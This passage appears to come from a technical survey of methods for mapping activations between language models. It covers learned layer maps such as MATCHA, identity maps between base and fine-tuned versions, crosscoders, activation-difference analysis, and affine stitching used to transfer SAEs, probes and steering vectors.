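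The kind of text also matters. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, sentences with scrambled words aligned across models nearly as well as intact sentences at the first layer. With depth, the scrambled sentences aligned less well, while paraphrases moved closer to the intact sentences. This is consistent with early layers aligning on words and later layers on meaning. A pairing chosen using word lists may therefore be wrong for ordinary prose.

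Instead of assuming a rule, one can score every pair of layers and let the scores decide. A popular score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the two models relate the same examples to each other, so the widths need not match. With X and Y as the centred source and receiver activations, its linear form is

CKA = ‖Y X^T‖² / (‖X X^T‖ ‖Y Y^T‖)

The similarity score ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations and uniform scaling. The simplest way to use it is to pair each receiver layer with the source layer that scores highest with it. This can match several receiver layers to the same source layer and leave other source layers unused.

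Optimal transport matches all the layers at once. Each source layer has a fixed amount of weight to distribute among the receiver layers, and each receiver layer must receive a fixed amount. The method chooses the distribution with the lowest total dissimilarity, where each pair of layers counts in proportion to the weight assigned to it. A source layer can split its weight among several receiver layers, so the correspondence is soft. The hierarchical version first solves a smaller problem of the same kind for every pair of layers, matching their individual features, and uses the resulting total as the dissimilarity between the two layers.

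### MATCHA: learning the layer map

Sudakov and colleagues train the pairing and the map together, with a method called MATCHA. It takes the source's activations at all layers for one token and predicts the receiver's activations at all layers for the same token. Stack the source activations in a matrix H, with one row per layer. The layer map is then

α(H) = softmax(Q (H W_K)^T / √d)

W_K is a learned matrix that turns each source activation into a key, a vector of d numbers. Q holds a learned query vector of the same length for each receiver layer. The dot product of a query and a key scores how useful that source layer is for that receiver layer. The softmax turns each receiver layer's scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 3 and 2 for three neighbouring source layers, with very low scores elsewhere, give weights of about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The keys depend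 on the activations, so the weights can change from prompt to prompt.

The weights mix the source layers, and a feature map then carries the mixture into the receiver's space:

M = α(H) H

Z = M W

output = Z + FF(Z)

All the layers share a single matrix W and a single small two-layer network FF. Without FF, the feature map would be linear. Training is direct matching with a squared-error loss. Before fitting, each layer's activations are rescaled by one mean and one standard deviation so that layers with large activations don't dominate the loss.

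MATCHA takes its data from LIMA, a small and varied set of conversations, with 1,030 for training and validation and 300 prompts for testing. It uses only the prompts, and only the activation at each prompt's final token, the one position where the activation can depend on the whole prompt. The seven models come from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and have 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model can be the source or receiver for any other, which gives 42 ordered pairs.

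The learned weights roughly pair layers at equal relative depth. Later receiver layers draw on later source layers, and each receiver layer draws on several neighbouring source layers. When the two models differ in depth, the pairing deviates from equal relative depth around the middle of the network. Model pairs that include Gemma 2 2B have a less clear pattern and lower scores.

In principle, training could have found a one-to-one pairing, so the architecture doesn't force the bands. Sudakov and colleagues prove that if one source layer's score exceeds all the others in its row by a margin m, the weights in that row differ from a one-to-one choice by at most 2(L_A − 1)e^(−m) in total. With 28 source layers and a margin of 10, that is about 0.002. They also prove that queries and keys producing any such pairing exist, provided that a linear function can identify the layer an activation came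 from.

### How much the learned pairing helps

The main tests measure retrieval in both directions. Recall starts from a translated activation and looks for its native partner, and precision does the reverse. The most informative baseline keeps MATCHA's feature map and training but fixes the pairing at equal relative depth:

| Source compared with receiver | Recall, relative depth | Recall, MATCHA | Precision, relative depth | Precision, MATCHA |
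|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of layers | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| More layers | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Fewer layers | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

(The paper calls these groups same-size, bigger to smaller and smaller to bigger, but it sorts them by number of layers. Qwen2.5 3B, with 36 layers, counts as bigger than Qwen2.5 7B, with 28.)

MATCHA's gain over the baselines is largest between model families. It also appears when the models have the same number of layers, so it isn't just a correction for rounding. But on the one score that uses the receiver's output matrix to turn activations into next-token predictions, MATCHA beats the best baseline by only 0.005 to 0.014, with scores of 0.42 to 0.46. Better retrieval may therefore make little difference to what the receiver would do with the activations.

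The fixed rules also gave similar results. For sources with more layers, counting back from the output and using equal relative depth both had a recall of 0.76, even though the two rules can differ by many layers. Counting back had lower precision, at 0.87 against 0.92.

Other baselines did worse, partly for reasons unrelated to pairing. Command-V, which fits a separate regression for each pair of layers, had a recall of 0.54 to 0.63. It had about a thousand training activations per layer, fewer than the width of any of the seven models, and least squares overfits in that situation. MATCHA shares one feature map across all layers, so it has many more examples to fit that map. The CKA baseline's recall was in the same range as Command-V's. It passes the CKA scores through a softmax, and since they lie between 0 and 1, the best layer can get at most e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the worst unless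 something sharpens the scores first. The baseline may therefore have averaged over the whole network, and picking the single best CKA layer might do better. Hierarchical optimal transport found the right partner at most 4% of the time.

To test whether the bands matter, Sudakov and colleagues kept only the k source layers with the largest weights for each receiver layer and rescaled those weights to sum to 1. Retrieval was much worse with k = 1, and the full map beat every value of k they tried. However, they appear to have cut down a trained map without retraining the feature map, which had learned to expect mixtures. If so, the test is biased towards the full map. The comparison with relative depth is fairer, because that baseline trained on single layers from the start, and it also favours the full map.

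The evidence that the weights must depend on the prompt is weaker. Two variants with fixed learned weights did worse than MATCHA. But when Sudakov and colleagues averaged MATCHA's trained weights over held-out prompts and froze them, the frozen version had the best precision of any method on 21 of the 42 pairs and the lowest squared error on 21. On other pairs it did much worse than before freezing. From Qwen2.5 3B to Gemma 2 2B, for example, recall fell from 0.78 to 0.28. A fixed many-to-many map is therefore often enough, but each pair needs checking.

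Retrieval is also a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer. Sudakov and colleagues trained linear probes on each receiver to detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions, then applied each receiver's best probe to translated source activations. They measured AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. MATCHA scored 0.68 when the source and receiver had the same number of layers, 0.66 when the source had more and 0.69 when it had fewer. Pairing hookpoints at equal relative depth scored 0.65, 0.65 and 0.66 respectively. The difference for deeper sources, 0.658 against 0.654, is within the variation between training runs. Optimal transport, which did very poorly at retrieval, scored between 0.64 and 0.65. MATCHA without FF did not have the best recall on any pair, but it had the best AUC on 11 pairs, compared with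 9 for the full version.

All of these are weak detectors. The comparison ranks the maps, but it does not show whether the maps or the probes cause the weakness, or how much the translation lowered the AUC. That would require the AUC of the same probes on the receiver's own activations.

Learned layer maps also transferred the effect of steering vectors better, on average, than fixed ones did.

### Patching through a many-to-many map

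A band of source layers doesn't necessarily mean that information is scattered across the network. Each layer adds to the stream, so neighbouring activations have most of their content in common. Take weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21 on source layers 9, 10 and 11. Ignoring the rescaling, and writing F_l for what is added between layer l and the next, the mixture is

0.21 h_9 + 0.58 h_10 + 0.21 h_11 = h_9 + 0.79 F_9 + 0.21 F_10

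The mixture includes everything up to layer 9 at full strength, most of the next contribution and a little of the one after. This soft cut-off over a narrow band of depth would be useful if the receiver does some things slightly earlier than the source and others slightly later.

Still, it complicates patching, because what one source hookpoint held is spread over several hookpoints in the receiver. If a researcher changes the activation at source layer 18 by δ, with the weights held fixed and FF left out, the translated activation at receiver layer l changes by α_{l,18} δW. For example, if source layer 18 has weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 for receiver layers 13, 14 and 15, the translated activations at those layers change by 0.2δW, 0.5δW and 0.2δW.

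Adding all three to the receiver would make the edit too large, because the residual stream carries the first addition forward to layer 14 and the first two to layer 15. Layer 15 would end up with 0.9 δW, where the map predicted 0.2 δW. To match the map, one would add 0.2 δW at layer 13, add 0.3 δW at layer 14, and subtract 0.3 δW at layer 15. Even this assumes that the receiver's layers pass the edit along unchanged.

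With replacement patches, overwriting layer 14 and then layer 15 at the same token erases whatever the receiver computed at that token from the first patch. The first patch's effect survives only in what attention has already passed to later tokens. Overwriting just one layer avoids this but leaves out the part of the source activation that the map assigns to other layers.

The bands also make it harder to tell at which layer information becomes available, which patching can show within one model. A translated activation for receiver layer 14 may include a contribution that the source made several layers past the matching depth. If the patch works, it may have given the receiver a result that neither model would have had at that depth. Because the weights depend on the prompt, the mixture can also change between the clean and corrupted prompts of a patching experiment, adding a difference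 unrelated to the information being tested.

MATCHA was also fitted only to final tokens, so like other such maps it may not work in the middle of a sentence, where it would have to work for the John-and-Mary experiment. Its training prompts were in chat format, so the final token was probably the same formatting marker nearly every time. To make a claim about one place in the receiver, it is probably better to fit a map between a single pair of hookpoints, accept the poorer fit, and repeat the experiment with neighbouring source layers to see whether the result changes.

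## Versions that share a base model

Many of the version pairs that people care about are a base model and its fine-tune, or two fine-tunes of the same base. These pairs avoid most of the difficulties of fitting and pairing. The tokenizer, width and depth usually match, so layer 14 of one model is the obvious match for layer 14 of the other. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and often changes them only slightly, so the 300th number in the residual stream probably plays much the same role before and after. One can therefore try copying activations directly from one model to the other, without a map.

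### No map as the baseline

Using no map is the same as using the identity map, T(h) = h, which needs no data and cannot overfit. Fitting a map between related versions helps only if the learned map outperforms the identity map.

A high R² doesn't establish that. Suppose that copying raw activations has an R² of 0.95 on held-out text and a fitted map has 0.96. The map sounds excellent, but it removes only a fifth of the error that copying leaves. With X and Y as the raw activations, a more informative score is

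improvement over identity = 1 − ‖T(X) − Y‖² / ‖X − Y‖²

which is 0.2 in this example and negative for a map that is worse than none.

Fitted maps can easily be worse than none. Least squares overfits when tokens are scarce, and ridge regression pulls W towards zero, which is the wrong target for two nearly identical models. It makes more sense to pull W towards the identity, by minimising ‖WX − Y‖² + λ‖W − I‖². The solution is

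W = (Y X^T + λI)(X X^T + λI)^(-1)

Ridge regression that penalizes a map's distance from the identity is the same as fitting an ordinary ridge map to the differences Y − X and adding it to the identity. With very little data, the fitted map stays close to the identity, and it moves away only as evidence accumulates.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, compared the identity with fitted maps on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version with further training on mathematics. The fitted maps were a reordering of the coordinates, a reordering with sign flips, and a rotation. The test moved an SAE dictionary and a sentiment steering vector at layer 14:

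| What moves | No map | Reordering | Reordering with signs | Rotation | Built on the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, Base to Math (unexplained variance, lower is better) | 0.673 | 0.817 | 0.942 | 1.115 | 0.329 |
| Steering, Base to Math (effect, higher is better) | 1.176 | 1.133 | 1.144 | 1.342 | 1.716 |
| Steering, Math to Base (effect, higher is better) | 0.938 | 0.891 | 0.851 | 0.794 | 1.433 |

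Transferring without a map gave the best result in two of the table's three rows. In the third, the rotation achieved 78% of the effect of the receiver's own vector, compared with 69% without a map, but with the SAE it did worse than always predicting the mean. Transferring without a map was not especially good either, since the borrowed SAE left twice as much variance unexplained as a new one. The comparison leaves out general affine maps, which might do better.

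This is partly because a coordinate can keep its index while its values change. The best one-to-one matching between the Base and Math models paired 96.2% of coordinates with their own index, but the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30. If two coordinates have equal variance and correlation ρ, copying one into the other has an R² of 2ρ − 1, which is −0.4 for ρ = 0.3. The identity may therefore be the best one-to-one matching and still be a poor way to replace an activation.

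Matching shapes are not enough to justify using the identity map, which copies activations unchanged. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have the same width but come from separate pretraining runs. Sweeney found that copying activations between them gave an R² of −0.97, close to the −1 that the same formula gives for unrelated vectors. A rotation reached 0.15 and ridge regression 0.47. These two models therefore need a learned map, even though their names suggest a closer relationship than the names of Qwen2.5-1.5B and some of its descendants do.

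### Patching between a base model and its fine-tunes

Researchers patched activations between related models without a map well before the recent work on learned maps. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which a model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic data that had nothing to do with boxes, answered 82% correctly.

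The three models mostly use the same components. Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads that reproduce all of Llama-7B's accuracy on their own. The same heads, at the same positions, recover 88% to 89% of the accuracy of the two fine-tunes. To find where the improvement came from, they ran a fine-tune and Llama-7B on the same prompt and copied the fine-tune's activations at these heads into Llama-7B, which raised its accuracy. Llama-7B could therefore use the fine-tune's activations unchanged, which would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had changed the coordinates much.

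Copying can also go the other way, from base to fine-tune. A small experiment in August 2026 used this to repair Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The fine-tuning used a LoRA, a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones frozen, so it probably did not move the coordinates far. A search over 1,008 attention heads and slices of multilayer perceptrons selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. Copying in the clean model's activations at those heads raised the number of held-out answers rated safe from 3 to 27 out of 36, as judged blind by a language model. The clean model had 30 rated safe.

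Putting three safe example answers in the prompt produced 23 safe answers, compared with 10 from removing a single direction and 1 from removing a crosscoder feature. With the examples, nine answers were still unsafe, while copying the heads left one unsafe answer, the same number as the clean model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after some retuning of the search, copying the heads raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, while the clean model gave 24.

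The experiment also shows why patching studies should examine the model's written answers. Adding the average difference between the two Qwen models to the clean one cut its preference for safe over unsafe multiple-choice answers from 25.1 logits to −0.2. But 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 with no intervention and 12 with a random direction of the same size. These counts are rough because the experiment used one seed and few questions, and nobody has repeated the test on a model whose weights all changed in fine-tuning.

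A more drastic version replaces whole layers. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) gradually replaced the layers of Gemma 2 2B with those of its chat version, without using a map to translate the residual stream between them. The mixed models still worked. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt style. When asked who trained it, the model at first answered OpenAI, and it gave the correct answer, Google, only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25.

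### Relabelled coordinates

Coordinates could in principle come apart without any change in behaviour. Most current models normalise the stream with RMSNorm before each layer reads it:

RMSNorm(h)_i = γ_i h_i / √(mean of h_j² over all coordinates j)

where γ_i is a learned gain for coordinate i. The denominator depends only on squares, so it is the same if one reorders the coordinates or flips the signs of some of them. If one also reorders the gains, and reorders and flips the matching rows or columns of every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, the model computes exactly the same function. A stream with d coordinates has 2^d × d! such relabellings.

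General rotations also keep the denominator the same, but they mix coordinates that have different gains, so they are exact symmetries of the residual stream only after the gains are multiplied into the neighbouring matrices. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Flipping only some of the signs would change that mean, so in those models either all the signs must flip or none can.

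Signs matter for steering. Suppose a relabelling sends the stream (a, b, c) to (c, −a, b). The steering vector (1, 0, 0) then becomes (0, −1, 0). Someone who found the right coordinate but missed the sign would use (0, 1, 0) and push the model in the opposite direction.

To recover an unknown relabelling, Sweeney runs both models on the same text and computes the correlation C_ij between each source coordinate i and each receiver coordinate j. The procedure then chooses the one-to-one matching π that maximises

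Σ_i |C_{i,π(i)}|

and gives each pair the sign of its correlation. A standard assignment algorithm finds the best matching exactly. The absolute value is essential. A coordinate with a flipped sign has a strongly negative correlation with its true partner, so a method that maximises the plain correlation actively avoids the right answer. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a known random relabelling, plain matching recovered just under half of the coordinates, while matching by absolute value recovered all of them.

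Ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave a model's coordinates mostly in the same order. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, SmolLM2-360M and Llama-3.2-1B, the best matching between the base and instruction-tuned versions paired every coordinate with the one at the same index. The order is preserved well enough to identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its true parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 100% of coordinates, its nearest other relative on 91.5%, and the separately pretrained Qwen2-1.5B on 0.2%.

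Sweeney's test of steering between fine-tuning runs therefore had to create the problem artificially, by relabelling each copy at random before training. It used nine runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B and nine of Llama-3.2-1B. The first method matched checkpoints two training steps apart and chained the maps from one finished run back to the base model, then forward to the other run. The second method matched each finished run directly to the base. The table gives the effect of a transferred sentiment vector as a percentage of the effect of a vector extracted from the receiver itself.

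| Model and training steps | Coordinates recovered by chaining | Steering effect, chained maps | Steering effect, single-step maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 200 | 96.2% | 103.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1,500 | 91.1% | 80.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 200 | 88.6% | 99.1% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 1,500 | 66.9% | 68.4% | 38.9% |

Chaining's strong results here come from a comparison with single-step maps, which are a weak baseline. For Qwen, the single-step maps recovered only 11% to 17% of the coordinates, while matching the two finished runs directly to each other recovered about 60%. The steering test did not include direct matching. A few bad matches can also ruin a chain. In one Llama run, two bad matches out of 750 scrambled nearly all the coordinates, and the later steps could not reverse this even though almost all of them were correct.

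The relabelling planted at the start stayed correct throughout training, so keeping it unchanged recovered 100% of the coordinates. For two ordinary fine-tuning runs, where nothing is planted, the equivalent is to use no map. The results suggest that steering vectors survive a few hundred steps of separate fine-tuning almost intact. The effect of 1,500 steps is harder to judge, because the drop in steering reflects both errors in the chained maps and real differences between the models.

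### Reusing a dictionary

If a chat model keeps its base model's activation coordinates, an SAE trained on the base model should work on the chat model without changes. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* by replacing a middle-layer activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the base model's SAE did almost as well as one trained on the chat model, though it used more features per token. Results were similar on Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

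The borrowed SAEs failed on a small number of tokens with unusually large activations, mostly the marker that opens a text. These made up at most 0.22% of tokens in any of the models, but poor reconstructions of them damaged everything downstream, so the main results exclude them. Transfer also failed altogether on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose chat version has weights unusually far from the base model's. The size of the weight change is therefore worth checking before trusting the identity map.

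The base SAE can be repaired with little extra training, at least for Mistral. Kissane and colleagues trained it for another 5 million tokens on the chat model's activations, after which it matched a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million, including on the tokens with large activations. They did not check whether the repaired features were as easy to interpret. Their measure of success is also lenient, because it compares the damage from using the SAE's reconstruction with the damage from deleting the activation entirely, which severely disrupts the model.

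### Crosscoders

A dictionary made for one model cannot describe features that only the other model has. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a single dictionary for both. For each token, its encoder reads both models' activations and produces one set of feature strengths f_j. Each model has its own decoder:

ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j^base + b^base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_j^chat + b^chat

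Training minimises the reconstruction error in both models while keeping the number of active features small. This produces pairs of directions, d_j^base and d_j^chat, that represent the same concept in each model. The pairs can show which directions the two models share. If d_j^base has a length near zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. The method isn't quite a learned map, because the encoder takes the receiver's activation as input as well as the source's.

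That inference can be wrong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe two ways in which the original training method makes shared features look unique to the chat model. Both come from its L1 penalty, which adds to the loss an amount proportional to

f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

*Complete shrinkage* affects features that are weaker in the base model. If a feature with strength 1 truly contributes a length c to an activation, and the decoder gives it length s, the loss is (c − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature whose true contribution has length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets decoder lengths of 0.8 and 0. It then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

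*Latent decoupling* splits one shared feature into a base-only copy and a chat-only copy. The L1 penalty adds the lengths of the base and chat decoder vectors, so it is the same for the pair as for the single feature, and training does not favor the shared version.

Minder and colleagues check for both problems by measuring how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features that an L1 crosscoder found in Gemma 2 2B failed the check. They instead use BatchTopK, which drops the L1 penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text. Without the penalty, small features are no longer pushed to zero, and two copies of one feature take up two of the limited places. Most of the chat-only features that remained were genuine, including ones for false statements by the user and for several kinds of harmful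 request.

To test the features' causal effect, Minder and colleagues started from the identity baseline, copying the base model's layer-13 activations unchanged into the chat model. They used KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities moved from the chat model's own. Adding all the crosscoder's features cut the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more chat-specific half of the leading features cut the divergence over those first nine tokens by 50%, and the other half cut it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by decoder length did not identify the important ones.

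A much simpler patch did as well as the best half of the features. It used the chat model's activations at the formatting tokens that separate conversation turns, and the base model's activations everywhere else. Much of what chat training adds therefore passes through a few tokens, which would rarely appear in the training data of a map fitted mainly on ordinary web text.

Crosscoders may not be the best tool for closely related models. Dumas and colleagues trained an SAE directly on the difference between the chat and base activations. It recovered 88% of the divergence, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, and still recovered 82% when its dictionary had only 2,304 features. Patching in only the crosscoder's reconstruction error also recovered 60%, so a large part of the behaviour was in what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Unlike crosscoders, the difference method assumes the identity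 map, since subtracting one activation from another is meaningless unless their coordinates agree.

Narrow fine-tuning is harder for crosscoders to capture, because a small change in the activations contributes little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its limited features for other content. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the loss that trains the dictionary to predict the difference between the two models' activations, using only features that are not reserved for shared content. In tests on ten fine-tuned models, this method found features that steer the trained behaviour in all ten, while earlier crosscoders found them in at most six. Adding one such feature to a base model made its answer agree with a false claim from the fine-tuning data, that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F.

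The count of ten is somewhat generous. In a model trained to prefer cats, steering with one feature on unrelated prompts had weak and inconsistent effects, and the same feature made the base model talk more about animals in general. The method did pass a negative control, in which Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found no feature that looked specific to either copy.

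### What the average difference contains

Sometimes the difference between two versions is easy to interpret without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through models before and after narrow fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then scaled this average and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. Its answers resembled the fine-tuning data in content and format. For example, when asked for a joke, a model trained on false facts about cakes produced text resembling a baking manual.

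To measure how much the difference reveals about the fine-tuning, they gave these steered answers, and tokens decoded from the difference, to a language-model agent that had to guess the fine-tuning's purpose. Across 33 fine-tuned models, the agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases after asking the models at most five questions. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39% of cases with fifty questions.

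The probable cause is overfitting. All the fine-tuning texts share a theme, so the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. A patch supports this explanation. With δ as the average difference and P = δδ^T/‖δ‖², the patch replaces the fine-tuned activation with

P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned

so that only the component along δ comes from the base model. (P is a projection in the strict sense.) The patch made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. It made Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model better at predicting ordinary text. In Gemma 3 1B the result on ordinary text was unclear, because there even control directions did some damage, which suggests that its fine-tuning had moved the activations too far for copying without a map.

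Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, even at one part in ten, though some models then learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Success with narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be weak evidence of how easy it is to compare a base model with a normal chat version.

If a learned map's matrix W is the identity, its best-fitting bias is exactly the average difference between the two models' activations. The bias of an affine map from a base model to a narrow fine-tune may therefore encode the theme of the fine-tuning data, although fitting the bias over whole texts would dilute this trace, which is usually weaker at later tokens. A patch through the map could then preserve the fine-tuned behaviour regardless of what the source activation contained. One can test for this by patching in the map's output for the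 source's average activation, which equals the receiver's own average, and checking whether the behaviour remains.

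## Moving features between model sizes with an affine map

Activations of different lengths cannot be copied unchanged, so moving anything from a small model to a larger one in the same family requires a learned map. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between two model sizes in each of three families. They used the maps to move whole SAEs, probes and steering vectors. Some transfers worked well, and others hardly worked at all.

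### Two maps fitted together

Call the smaller model A and the larger one B, and let h_A and h_B be their activations for the same token. One map goes up and the other goes down:

T↑(h_A) = W↑ h_A + b↑

T↓(h_B) = W↓ h_B + b↓

Chen and colleagues train both at once by gradient descent. For each token, the loss is

d(T↑(h_A), h_B) + d(T↓(h_B), h_A) + α d(T↓(T↑(h_A)), h_A) + α d(T↑(T↓(h_B)), h_B)

where d is the mean squared difference between two vectors. The first two terms are ordinary direct matching. The other two penalise the maps for failing to invert each other, and α sets the strength of the penalty. After trying several values, they used α = 1 throughout. The third term could in principle reach zero, but the fourth cannot, because a trip through the narrower model always loses some directions.

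The training text is 180,000 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each sample has up to 512 tokens, or 128 for Gemma, and special tokens are left out.

The layers are paired by scoring every layer of B against a chosen layer of A with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA first drops the low-variance directions of both sets of activations, which are mostly noise. It then finds the pair of directions, one in each space, along which the activations correlate most strongly, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. An invertible linear map of either space leaves the correlations unchanged, so the score is a natural choice when the map between the models will be affine.

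SVCCA paired layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 4 of Pythia-160M, layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, and layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B. Matching layers by relative depth would have given layers 6, 12 and 32 of the larger models.

### What the stitched models lose

The first test replaces every activation at the chosen layer with a translated one, then runs the receiver's remaining layers. The table gives the next-token loss, which is the average of −log(probability of the correct token), so lower is better.

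| Pair | A alone | B alone | Up, into B | Down, into A | Up and back down | Down and back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

Stitching from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one gives a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the larger model alone. The stitched model therefore typically gives the correct token about 2.5 times (e^0.92) less probability than the larger model does. It also does much worse than Gemma 2 2B alone, and none of the six one-way combinations beats the smaller model of its pair.

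Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the result in both directions. Mapping from A to B gives B's later layers only what A's early layers computed from the text, and an affine map can't supply computation that A never did. Mapping from B to A has to drop part of B's richer activation, and A's less capable later layers must do the remaining computation. This limit has been observed but may not always hold, since B's stronger later layers could in principle make better use of A's activations than A does. It also doesn't explain why the Pythia and Gemma combinations fall so far short of the smaller model.

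In all three families, mapping from the larger model to the smaller one raised the loss less, as a percentage of the receiver's own loss, than mapping in the other direction. The gap was largest in Gemma, where the loss rose by 8.3% from larger to smaller and by 39% from smaller to larger. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), which maps circuits (the sets of components that carry out a task) between models, also found that going from a larger model to a smaller one is often easier. Part of the asymmetry in the losses comes from the baseline, because a map into the larger model is compared with a better model's loss.

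### Why a good round trip proves little

The round trips look far better than the one-way maps. Sending A's activations up and back down raises the loss by at most 0.02 in any family. This result is easy to overinterpret because the round trip, as defined in the loss, only applies one map after the other and runs no layer of B. Tedeschini's *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures* describes the trip differently, as A, then B, then A again each processing the text.

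If one map scrambled A's coordinates at random and a second map unscrambled them, the round trip would also recover A's activations exactly, but the first map would not produce activations that B can use.

The inversion penalty makes the problem worse. Suppose each activation is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two models' activations have a correlation of 0.8. Without the penalty, least squares multiplies by 0.8 in each direction, so a round trip multiplies by 0.64. A weaker correlation would produce more shrinkage, so the shrinkage indicates how loosely the two are related. With α = 1, the best multiplier rises to about 0.96 in each direction, and the round trip multiplies by 0.92. The round-trip error is then less than 1% of the variance, but each one-way map has an error of 38%, slightly more than the 36% without the penalty.

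The round trip from B still helps locate the source of the losses. The one-way trip from A and the round trip from B both end with T↑, so both give B vectors from the same restricted subspace. For Gemma, vectors from this subspace can give a loss as low as 2.66, which is 0.30 above normal. The missing dimensions therefore account for at most 0.30 of the 0.92 lost in going up from A. The remaining 0.62 or more arises because T↑ maps A's activations to the wrong place within the subspace. By the same reasoning, missing dimensions account for at most 0.15 of the 0.85 lost in Pythia and 0.04 of the 0.31 lost in GPT-2. Most of the loss comes from differences in what the two models compute, at least as far as one can judge from an affine map.

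### How an SAE passes through the maps

An SAE trained on A has an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_e h_A + b_e)

ĥ_A = W_d f + b_d

where f holds the feature strengths and σ is the step that sets most of them to zero. To use this SAE on B, translate B's activation down, encode it, decode it, and translate the result back up. Substituting T↓(h_B) for h_A in the encoder gives

f = σ(W_e (W↓ h_B + b↓) + b_e) = σ((W_e W↓) h_B + (W_e b↓ + b_e))

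and applying T↑ to the decoder's output gives

ĥ_B = W↑ (W_d f + b_d) + b↑ = (W↑ W_d) f + (W↑ b_d + b↑)

These two lines have exactly the form of an SAE on B, so its weights can be written down without any training:

| Part of the SAE | On A | On B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder matrix | W_e | W_e W↓ |
| Encoder bias | b_e | W_e b↓ + b_e |
| Decoder matrix | W_d | W↑ W_d |
| Decoder bias | b_d | W↑ b_d + b↑ |

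Both maps fold into the weights because σ acts on the feature strengths and the maps act outside it. A non-linear map would not fold in this way.

Each SAE feature has two directions. The up map, without its bias, transfers the direction that the feature writes, a column of W_d. The transpose of the down map transfers the direction that detects the feature, a row of W_e. If the two maps are not close to inverses of each other, the transferred feature could detect one thing and write another, which is one reason for the inversion penalty. Another reason is that when the original SAE reconstructs A's activations almost perfectly, the transferred SAE turns B's activation h_B into roughly T↑(T↓(h_B)), so it can be accurate only if this round trip approximately recovers h_B.

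### What the transferred SAE costs

Chen and colleagues measure the share of variance each SAE leaves unexplained, and how much the next-token loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. The last column shows the loss increase from B's round trip alone, calculated from the previous table.

| Pair | Unexplained, on A | Unexplained, moved to B | Loss increase, on A | Loss increase, moved to B | Loss increase, round trip |
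|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
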